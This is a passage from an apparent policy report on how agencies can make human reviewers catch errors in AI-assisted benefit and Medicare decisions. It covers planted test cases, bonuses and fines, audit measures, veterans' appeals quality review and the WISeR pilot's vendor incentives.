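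An agency can plant an error by altering a correct output, or by reusing an old case in which somebody corrected the system's mistake. Pike's case would be suitable once the agency had corrected it. Reviewers should find old mistakes harder to recognise as plants because the system really made them, but an agency with an accurate system may have few of them.

The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors. A reviewer's effort on an ordinary case depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a planted error. If she puts the chance at 4% instead of 5%, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the altered cases all name employers that don't exist, she can learn to investigate those and approve the rest without checking them. The agency would then record a perfect score and pay her every bonus, even though she missed every real error.

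Yin and colleagues argue that planted errors can safely be easier to correct than real ones, as long as noticing them takes the same careful reading.

Their model also assumes that a reviewer departs from the output only when she has found an error, so it leaves out a simpler trick. If every planted error is a wrongful stop, she can override every stop without reading anything and earn 50p per case. The agency can prevent this by also planting stops it knows are right and paying her for leaving those alone. If it plants each kind at a rate of 5% and pays £10 for each right answer, her best choice is again to review carefully, with an effort of 0.5. The average bonus triples to 75p per case, but it still doesn't depend on how often the system errs.

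Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated reviewers, which they had programmed to work harder for a bonus, so the results are no evidence that real people would. Combined with a method for choosing which cases to send to people, the scheme cut the budget needed to reach a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. It still did better than its rivals when the simulated reviewers responded to money only 25% to 75% as strongly as the designers had assumed.

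### Penalties for missed errors

Yin and colleagues, like Fahn and colleagues, assume that an employer can't take money away from a reviewer. If it could, the contracting paradox would largely disappear. Suppose the system errs in 0.1% of cases, and the agency pays the reviewer 37.5p per case but fines her £500 for each error she misses. She again chooses an effort of 0.5, because each unit of effort saves her £500 × 0.001 = 50p in expected fines. She misses an average of one error per 2,000 cases, so her fines average 25p per case. She keeps 12.5p, exactly enough to compensate for her effort.

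Her income would vary widely, though. Over 2,000 cases she would earn £750 before fines, but there is about a 26% chance that she would miss at least two errors and owe the agency £250 or more.

Few reviewers would sign such a contract, and many could not pay the fines. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites Shavell (1986) and Summers (1983), who showed that liability is effectively capped at what the liable person has. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, is writing about firms that promise compensation if human oversight fails, but the cap is surely much lower for an hourly worker.

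Courts may also refuse to enforce a large fine. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sum charged for breaching a contract is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. An agency would have to argue that its interest in accurate decisions justifies charging a reviewer £500 for one mistake in work that pays 37.5p.

A fine also works only for errors the agency discovers. In the earlier example, appeals exposed 60 of the 200 wrongful stops, or 30%. If the agency learned of only that share of the errors its reviewer missed, it would have to raise the fine to about £1,700 to get the same effort.

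Appeals also expose almost none of the wrongful approvals. If the agency fined a reviewer only for wrongful stops, she would be safest approving everyone, and if it fined her only for wrongful approvals, as an agency worried about fraud might, she would be safest agreeing with every stop.

The most serious objection to fines is probably that they give reviewers a reason to hide their mistakes. A reviewer who realises in May that she missed an error in March can still get the claimant's money back, but reporting the error would cost her £500. Milder consequences, such as retraining reviewers who miss many planted errors, would make mistakes easier to admit, but would also give reviewers less reason to check.

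### An experiment with three pay schemes

Holstein and colleagues suggest paying a reviewer a bonus θ for each correct answer she reaches independently. The bonus exactly offsets her effort when θ = λ/P_H, which for Pike's reviewer would be £15 ÷ 0.95, or about £15.80. She would then accept the system's output only if it was at least as likely to be right as she was.

Unlike a reward for correct decisions, this bonus does not have to grow as errors become rarer, because it pays the reviewer for doing the work, whether or not she finds errors. But the employer has to know whether she did the work, and usually has to take her word for it.

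Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 online workers in the United States, with 60 on each of three pay schemes. The workers had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw the AI's suggested category and its confidence with each photograph. They could accept the suggestion, or open a screen that no longer showed it and choose from all 16 categories.

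The baseline scheme paid 6p for every correct answer, however the worker reached it. The flat scheme paid 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if the worker chose it on the second screen. The targeted scheme also paid 3p for a correct answer, plus a 6p bonus for using the second screen only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. Everyone could earn up to £1.80, on top of £1 for taking part.

| | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
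|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Suggestions accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer independently, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept a suggestion outright, but hardly affected how many answers they got right. With the flat bonus, many workers seem to have opened the second screen, entered the answer the AI had just shown them, and collected the extra 3p. Some said afterwards that they had done this even when they agreed with the AI. The 45.4% figure is probably higher than the true rate of copying, because the AI was right about half the time and an honest worker would often have reached the same answer. But an agency that paid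 a flat bonus for every independent review should expect that many of the reviews won't actually be independent.

The targeted bonus did better, particularly on photographs where people tend to beat the AI, but it also slowed people down, and they reported a higher mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 at baseline and 17.0 with the flat bonus. The lower output would be a real drawback for an agency with a long backlog.

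The differences in accuracy may be due to chance. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary *t*-test on a difference of that size gives a *t* of about 0.5, and significance usually requires about 2. They report values of 5 and 6, apparently because their method of weighting treats each person as many separate observations. The fall in outright acceptance is more than ten times as large as the differences in accuracy and would be significant on any reasonable test. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that bonuses change how people behave but little evidence that they improve decisions.

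### Sending people to the uncertain cases

The targeted bonus encourages people to work on cases where the AI is unsure, where errors are not rare. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a more direct approach at Google DeepMind, using human verdicts in place of the AI's for such cases. An AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models and judged 87.7% of them correctly. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human raters. Using the human verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict.

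Rewarding reviewers for checking costs much less when the AI makes errors more often. In Yin and colleagues' simple model, an agency must pay reviewers £4.07 per correct decision to catch half of the errors when the AI errs in 12.3% of cases, but only £1.27 when it errs in 39.5%.

However, Jain and colleagues' figures also imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences that no person would have checked. A benefits system could easily make the mistake in Pike's file with high confidence, because an exact match of surname and date of birth doesn't look uncertain. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Alex Moehring suggests that fully automating the confident decisions may give better results than keeping a person nominally involved in all of them. That may well be true on average, but people like Pike would then depend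 entirely on being able to appeal.

Cachon's main advice in the same discussion is to make checking faster and easier, which lowers λ. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers some support. When an explanation made the AI's mistakes obvious, participants followed none of its wrong answers, though this result was exploratory and may not hold with more people. An agency could show the reviewer the name and national insurance number on the payroll record beside the claimant's own, which would cost little and make a mismatch hard to miss.

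### From online workers to caseworkers

Holstein and colleagues' photograph task differs from casework in important ways. Their AI was wrong about half the time, so the experiment did not test whether people keep checking when errors are rare. Everything a worker needed was in the photograph, whereas the proof that Pike had no job was at an employer's payroll office. The task took workers about 12 minutes, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. Holstein and colleagues note that promotion, colleagues' opinions and professional commitment motivate staff in ways their payments could not reproduce, and that bonuses are harder to introduce where people earn fixed salaries.

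Other evidence on whether money makes people check is mixed. In the 2022 research on explanations, a preregistered test found that larger bonuses reduced over-reliance. But a small accuracy bonus made no clear difference among the 2,784 workers who checked greenhouse gas figures in the experiment described earlier.

Caseworkers may need a bonus less than online workers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, and these included all four that found no bias. The survey suggests that much of the bias arises because participants have no incentive to check. That is plausible, but experts also know more, so the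 comparison can't separate motive from skill. The 27 radiologists described earlier were doing their own kind of work, and wrong suggestions still misled them badly.

Lack of effort may not be the main problem. Moehring and colleagues studied hundreds of professional radiologists and found that those with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists used the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also overlooked that the AI was often looking at the same information they were, so they counted it twice. A bonus for departing from the AI's output would probably have made these radiologists less accurate.

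Before changing reviewers' pay, an agency could test why they miss errors by giving them old cases with known answers and as much time as they want. Reviewers who catch the errors in the test but miss similar ones in their daily work would probably need more time or a better reason to check, while those who miss them in both would need training or better information.

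## How to check the reviewers

An agency that wants to reward or retrain its reviewers first has to find out how many errors they miss. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but on its own it is a very poor measure of missed errors.

Two offices can have the same override rate even when one catches a much larger share of the system's errors. Suppose each office reviews 1,000 stopped claims and correctly overrides nine, a rate of 0.9%. In the northern office the system was wrong in 10 cases, so the reviewers found nearly all its errors. In the southern office it was wrong in 100, so the reviewers missed 91.

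To tell the two apart, the agency could draw 200 at random from the claims each office upheld and have a second team decide them afresh. The team should find about 18 wrong decisions from the southern office and probably none from the northern one.

Planted errors would also distinguish the two offices. If the agency added 50 to each office's queue, the northern reviewers would catch about 45 and the southern reviewers four or five. The agency could then estimate how often the system is wrong by dividing each office's override rate by the share of planted errors it caught. That gives 0.9% ÷ 0.9 = 1% in the north and 0.9% ÷ 0.09 = 10% in the south. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones and that reviewers rarely override a correct decision.

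### Six measures and how people game them

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, already recommends some of these checks. Its guidance on auditing AI systems, *Human review*, tells organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and to have a way of re-reviewing decisions in case one reviewer has been deciding wrongly. But reviewers and their managers can distort any measure once something depends on the result.

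| Measure | How people can game it | What makes gaming harder |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A reviewer with a target of 1% overrides ten cases in 1,000 at random | Checking a sample of the overrides |
| Time per case | She leaves the file open while doing something else | Logging which documents she opened and whom she called |
| Agreement between two reviewers | Both accept every output, or one copies the other | Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer |
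| Random re-examination | Managers have the checkers count only glaring mistakes | Having outsiders re-mark some of the same cases |
| Planted errors | Reviewers learn what the plants look like and warn each other | Reusing varied errors that the system really made |
| Reversal by a higher body | She grants every claim, since nobody appeals against a grant | Re-examining a sample of cases that nobody appealed |

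Agreement between reviewers is especially easy to misread. Two reviewers who approve every decision without opening the file agree on every case. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and two careful reviewers each independently catch 80% of the errors, they disagree on 3.2% of cases, so the careful pair looks slightly worse when judged by agreement.

The agency would learn more by comparing the errors each reviewer found. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a batch, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so her 30 are probably about half of all the errors, or 60 in total. Together they found 50, which leaves about 10 that neither noticed. The number missed is likely to be higher if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of errors.

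Disagreement can still be a useful warning. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) cites two judges in one US Social Security office who heard similar disability claims. One granted 89% and the other 19%. They can't both have been applying the rules well, although the figures alone don't show which was wrong.

An agency that chooses whose work to check can push decisions in one direction. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration's Bellmon review singled out judges who granted unusually many claims. Judges could reasonably conclude that they would avoid review by refusing more people. Litigation and political anger eventually ended the programme. The agency's appeals body now selects some cases at random and others by issue or type of facts, but not by judge.

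Checkers can learn little about any one reviewer from a random sample. If they redo 50 of a reviewer's cases and her true error rate is 10%, they will find five errors on average, but any number from one to nine would be unsurprising. If an agency ranked its staff on such figures, their positions would mostly depend on luck.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on random re-examination comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where judges decide appeals from veterans who have been refused benefits, mostly for disability. From 1998 the Board ran a quality review programme that did not involve AI. Experienced staff attorneys checked a random sample of draft decisions before the Board issued them. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum suggesting a correction. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce remands,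 which are cases that the next court up, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, sends back to the Board.

For more than a decade the Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

Random selection made the programme a natural experiment, since reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the Board's records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when 5% to 10% of drafts went to review. Co-author David Ames had run the review office and had come to suspect that "our work was not benefiting veterans".

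He was right to worry, because review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The estimates were precise enough that a worthwhile benefit would have shown up.

The reason seems to be what the attorneys counted as an error. They were meant to flag whatever the court would reverse or remand. But in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Ho and Marcus report that the attorneys found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent back about three-quarters of them.

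That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems because, like an overturn rate, it depends on which decisions people appeal. The gap between the attorneys and the court on the same decisions is stronger evidence, and so is the finding that review did not change what happened on appeal.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because correcting errors conflicted with reporting high accuracy. If the attorneys flag 6% of drafts, the other 94% go out unchanged, so even perfect corrections can't reduce remands by much. To help more veterans, the attorneys would have had to flag far more drafts, which would have lowered the accuracy rate that the Board showed Congress.

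The standard was still lenient years later. In *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), Elizabeth Curda of GAO told Congress that attorneys looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable", and that an error counted only if most of the team and its chief agreed. In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against the Board's target of 92% (Curda, 2023). Over the four years to 2022, the court sent back at least part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

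Inadequate explanation of the Board's decision accounted for about three-quarters of the reasons for these remands. The Board argues that no statute defines an adequate explanation, which gives the court wide scope to find fault, and that the court rarely reverses the outcome. This defence has some merit, because a poorly explained refusal may still be correct. But the veteran has to wait for a new decision either way, and a check restricted to undebatable errors will miss most of the faults that send cases back to the Board.

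The judges were also free to ignore the memoranda, and the Board did not track whether they corrected anything. A single official calculated the accuracy rate, and the Board lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. The Board has since fixed some of these problems. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) page, judges now have to state in writing whether they accept each correction, and more than one official works on the calculation. The Board refused to study how consistent its judges are with one another, arguing that this would threaten their independence.

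Any agency that reviews a random sample of decisions can repeat the test that revealed this programme's flaws. Ho, Marcus and Ray advise checking whether decisions that reviewers passed as error-free do better on appeal than decisions nobody reviewed. If they don't, the agency should reconsider its standard. The comparison needs only records the agency should already have, and managers can't improve the result by telling reviewers to be lenient.

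### What speed does and doesn't reveal

The Board issued 52,661 decisions in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%, and still reported 94% accuracy. It seems likelier that the accuracy rate didn't capture additional mistakes than that the judges became much faster without making more.

According to SIEPR, each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case file ran to thousands of pages. In a 40-hour week, that allows 80 to 96 minutes per case, or less than three seconds a page for a 2,000-page file. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." Staff attorneys draft the decisions, so a judge need not read every page, but a judge with so little time depends heavily on the draft, including any errors in it.

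A reviewer checking an AI's recommendation has a finished answer in front of her and a target to meet. Very short review times are informative, because if she upholds a 40-page file in 20 seconds, she hasn't read it. Long times are only weak evidence of a careful review, and a compulsory minimum would probably just make people wait before clicking. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes laboratory searches for rare objects in which forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find more.

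An agency can't ignore speed, because slow reviews hurt everyone in the queue. Veterans waited an average of seven years for a disputed claim to be resolved. But the agency can measure delay across the whole office and hire accordingly, without setting individual quotas that make an afternoon on the phone look unproductive. In 2013 the Social Security Administration even capped the number of decisions each judge could make, at 960 a year, to protect quality.

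### Why people miss what they seldom see

Re-examination takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, a second team would have to redo about 5,000 of a reviewer's cases to see how she handled 50 errors. If the agency plants errors instead, it needs only 50 cases. Planted errors can also, in theory, keep a paid reviewer's effort up, as the previous section showed. Research on visual search suggests that they may help even without a bonus, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

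Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, drew attention to people's tendency to miss what they rarely see. In a simulated baggage search, people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers added to their normal clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

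People miss extremely rare targets even more often. In a game about spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer that nothing was there, but there was no reliable change in their ability to tell a target from its surroundings. The average shift in readiness was 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people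 and attributed most misses to mind wandering.

Telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift larger, presumably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. An agency might therefore make its reviewers less watchful by telling them each time they were right to agree with the system.

Planting extra targets and giving feedback on them seems to help people find rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, most of them containing a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from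 the feedback alone.

The most useful result for an agency came from 160 students who searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. By analogy, an agency that plants only mistyped dates of birth may train its reviewers to find those errors while they go on missing strangers' payroll records, like the one in Nora Pike's file. The agency would have to plant every kind of error it is worried about, and it would still need to re-examine a random sample of cases to look for kinds it hasn't thought of.

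These effects come from students looking at letters for a few seconds, so we shouldn't expect them to be the same size for caseworkers reading files. Planted cases may also have no advantage over a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. But a second reader doubles the work, while planted cases might add a tenth to it.

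### False guns at the airport

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale. Many countries require threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. In the system that Becker and colleagues describe, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

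Airports mainly use the scores for training and monitoring. Becker and colleagues think the false images might also directly improve detection of real weapons, but their own evidence comes from tests using letters on a screen.

Some of the images contain visual flaws or show implausible situations, such as an object where it could not physically be. For this reason, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate the realism of a representative sample in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* A screener who recognises the flaws can score well without being better at finding a real bomb.

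Baggage screening is unusually well suited to planted errors because the image contains everything the screener needs, the answer is known immediately, and the passenger loses a few seconds at most.

### Planting cases where people are waiting

A benefits office has none of these advantages. A realistic planted error modelled on Pike's case would need somebody to answer the phone and play the employer. If the agency avoids this trouble by planting only errors visible in the file, its reviewers may learn that the answer is always in the file and stop phoning people.

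Planted cases also take reviewers' time away from real ones. If they make up a tenth of the queue and the agency hires no extra reviewers, an eight-week backlog will take nearly nine weeks to clear. This may be worth it if reviewers then catch many more errors, but the people who wait longer may not be the ones who benefit. An agency with a long backlog should probably start with a much smaller share.

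The most serious risk is to real claimants. If managers alter the output in a live claim to test whether the reviewer notices, and she doesn't, a family could lose its rent money. Software could block the false decision, but it can fail, and the agency would have created the danger itself. Closed or invented cases are much safer. Closed cases contain private information, so the agency should change names and other identifying details without making the file look artificial.

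The ICO's guidance suggests a version called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. This could reveal whether she gives way too easily. In a live case, though, it might lead her to drop a correct override, so an agency should try it only on cases with no real claimant.

Secret tests can also damage trust between reviewers and managers. Reviewers need to know that some cases are planted and what will happen if they miss some, but not which cases they are. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend telling people the result of a check even when it finds no error, which would make the tests feel less like traps. Retraining a reviewer after a run of misses is easier to defend than docking her pay after one, since a single miss may be bad luck.

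Even under a fair scheme, a reviewer might mistake a strange but genuine case like Pike's for a test and treat the claimant as a puzzle. Managers can reduce this risk by never using planted cases in direct conversations with the public. They also have to remove every planted case from the agency's records afterwards, or the maintainers may train the next version of the model on errors the agency made up.

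## When the institution profits from errors

An organisation that measures its reviewers well still has to want errors found. If it earns money from each refusal, a reviewer who catches a wrongful one reduces its income, and its managers have little reason to hire more people like her.

### What a wrongful refusal is worth

Suppose Nora Pike's agency hands its fraud checks to a contractor. The agency values each stopped claim at £4,000 and pays the contractor a 25% contingency fee, or £1,000. The contractor earns the fee whether the claim it stops is fraudulent or legitimate, like Pike's, and earns nothing for leaving a claim alone.

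The usual safeguard is a clawback, which means that the agency takes back the fee if an appeal succeeds. Let *f* be the fee, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *r* the share of their appeals that succeed. The contractor keeps the fee for a wrongful stop with probability 1 − *ar*. If the agency also charges a penalty *F* for each reversal, the contractor's expected gain from a wrongful stop is

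(1 − *ar*) × *f* − *ar* × *F*.

The gain disappears when

*F* = *f* × (1 − *ar*)/(*ar*).

The table assumes that 80% of these appeals succeed.

| Wrongly refused people who appeal | Wrongful stops reversed | Average gain per wrongful stop, with clawback only | Penalty per reversal that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | £960 | £24,000 |
| 10% | 8% | £920 | £11,500 |
| 25% | 20% | £800 | £4,000 |
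| 50% | 40% | £600 | £1,500 |
| 100% | 80% | £200 | £250 |

With clawback alone, the contractor still gains in every row, because losing the fee only puts it back where it would have been if it had left the claim alone. At £200 per appeal and a 25% appeal rate, the cost of handling appeals takes only £50 off the £800.

The penalties in the last column are also too low for doubtful cases. They remove the gain from a stop that is certainly wrong, but if Pike's claim has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, the contractor still expects to make £300 by stopping it. To make the contractor stop only claims more likely to be fraudulent than honest, the agency has to make a wrongful stop cost it as much as a correct one earns. If a quarter of wrongly refused people appeal, the penalty has to rise from £4,000 to £9,000.

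The contractor can cheat Pike without anyone there planning to. Its managers only have to notice that income rises when they lower the fraud threshold from 80 to 70, and then not look very hard at the extra people they stop.

### How Medicare's AI pilot pays its vendors

Medicare is now testing a payment of this kind. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, doctors have rarely needed approval before treating someone. In January 2026, CMS, the agency in charge, began a six-year pilot of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private technology company uses AI to help decide requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can treat the patient without asking first, but the company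 reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

Reports disagree about what these vendors earn. The hospital trade body AHA wrote that CMS had indicated 10% to 20% of the savings, according to HFMA, while others give an upper limit of 25%. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) settles the question. The rate is 25% for every treatment in every state, though two adjustments can reduce the final payment. For each refused request, the vendor receives

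0.25 × *B* × (1 − *d*) × *m*.

Here *B* is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area, *d* is the share of claims that Medicare's existing contractors refused as medically unnecessary, and *m* is a quality multiplier of 100%, 95% or 90%.

Nerve stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). If *d* is 3%, the figure CMS used as an illustration when it invited companies to apply, a vendor with a good quality score gets about $4,170 for refusing one of these services and nothing for approving it.

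The vendor loses the fee if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the vendor approves it, or if an appeal succeeds. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the vendor pays for each new review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this as a reason for vendors to decide correctly the first time. It probably is for cheap treatments, but another hour of a clinician's time costs little compared with $4,170.

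Appeals are a limited check on WISeR's refusals. As AHA pointed out to CMS, a doctor can't appeal a refused request, only resubmit it or discuss it with the vendor. To gain a right of appeal, the doctor has to provide the treatment, submit the claim and have it denied. The doctor must also warn the patient beforehand that Medicare is unlikely to pay. Few patients will risk the bill for a nerve stimulator in the hope of winning an appeal. WISeR therefore probably belongs near the top of the table above, unless doctors keep resubmitting requests.

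The guide also seems to leave a gap, because it treats a request made 120 days or more after the first refusal as new. A vendor that wrongly refused a stimulator in January and approved a new request in June would apparently keep the January fee, even though Medicare ended up paying for the treatment.

### Clinician sign-off and quality penalties

As its main safeguard, CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's rules. Approvals don't need this review, so they cost the vendor less, which gives it a small reason to approve requests. But the clinicians work for the vendor. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that their sign-off protects patients only if they have enough time and the authority to override the AI, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The radiologists and job-centre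 advisers described earlier suggest that reviewers may lack the time or the authority.

CMS also audits the vendors' decisions and scores them on accuracy and speed. A vendor that earns 85% or more of the available points is paid in full. One that earns 60% to 84% loses 5% of its fees, and one that earns less loses 10%. A vendor that loses 10% could make up the loss by refusing 12% more requests of average value (1.12 × 0.9 ≈ 1.01).

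CMS also has stronger powers. It can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot. Removal would hurt the vendor, but CMS would then have to find another company or stop the pilot in that state, so a vendor may doubt that CMS would remove it. CMS has also said it will penalise vendors for high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). That penalty could backfire, because a vendor can lower its appeal rate by making appeals harder as well as by wrongly refusing fewer people.

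CMS's own actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) compares the design to Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors, whose similar pay drew years of complaints from doctors and hospitals about aggressive denials. Neither the warning nor the comparison is evidence of what the WISeR vendors have done.

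### Delays and refusals in the first months

EFF sued for the pilot's records and has published many of them. They show that vendors missed the three-day limit for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Texas vendor approved 62% of requests at first review, compared with a national average of 92% in traditional Medicare, though the two figures may well cover different treatments.

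Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington, had severe back pain and could not walk at the start of the year. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Virtix took three weeks to refuse him a steroid injection, and that he waited another four for approval. If CMS's rules worked as written, Virtix earned nothing from the refusal, but it also lost nothing beyond the cost of reviewing the request again.

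A rushed launch explains the delays better than the contingency payment does. A vendor earns a fee when it refuses a request but not when it leaves one unanswered, and slow answers lower its quality score. CMS announced the pilot in June 2025 and started it about six months later. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Innovaccer gave up its fees on all of those requests, so greed alone doesn't easily explain the decision.

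The refusals fit the incentive better, but that doesn't prove the incentive caused them. A high refusal rate might mean that vendors were turning down patients who qualified, that doctors had been requesting a lot of unnecessary treatment, or that clinics had not yet learned what paperwork to send. To tell these apart, independent doctors would have to decide a random sample of the refused requests afresh. CMS's audits might provide this evidence if CMS published the results.

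Within three months of the launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors for information or corrective action plans. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that in June 2026 CMS ordered Virtix to submit a plan because its decisions were slow. The order concerned turnaround times, so it doesn't show whether Virtix's refusals were right.

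### What the fall in treatment shows

The best evidence on the pilot's effects is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that over the first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, or about 110 a month per state. The other treatments in the pilot fell by 19.5%, or about 56 a month.

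The widely reported fall of "about 20%" therefore applies only to the smaller group. The two results imply that the average state had been providing about 731 injections and 289 other treatments a month in the data, and that the overall fall was about 16%.

The pilot probably caused this drop. Use of treatments that didn't need approval did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care in the six states is unlikely to explain it.

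But Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Suppose doctors in one area had been giving 100 injections a month, 30 of them unnecessary, and the pilot prevents 15. The number of injections falls by 15% whether the vendor chooses well and all 15 were unnecessary, or it chooses no better than chance and 10 or 11 of those 15 patients needed the injection.

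Some of the missing treatments may only be late, since the study covers the months when delays were widespread. In other cases, doctors may have decided that asking the vendor was too much trouble. Their patients have no refusal to contest, and an audit of the vendor's decisions will not find them.

The fall in volume is also a poor guide to savings. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on the pilot's treatments in 2024, and KFF found that spending on them had grown mainly because prices rose. On the day the pilot began, CMS introduced a fixed national price of about $127 per square centimetre, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expects the new price to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%, so crediting the pilot with that saving would greatly overstate what the vendors achieved.

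### The agency's case, and where the pilot stands

CMS has good reason to want some check on these treatments. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so a doctor who recommends an unnecessary operation also profits from an error. CMS argues that such treatment can cause infections and other complications, as well as cost patients money. It cited an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that the programme spent $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit, according to Medical Economics.

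The pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers, and it excludes emergency care and treatments where delay would pose a substantial risk. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running it, said it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care", according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Two health economists writing in The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims* think the pilot could save money but needs close monitoring.

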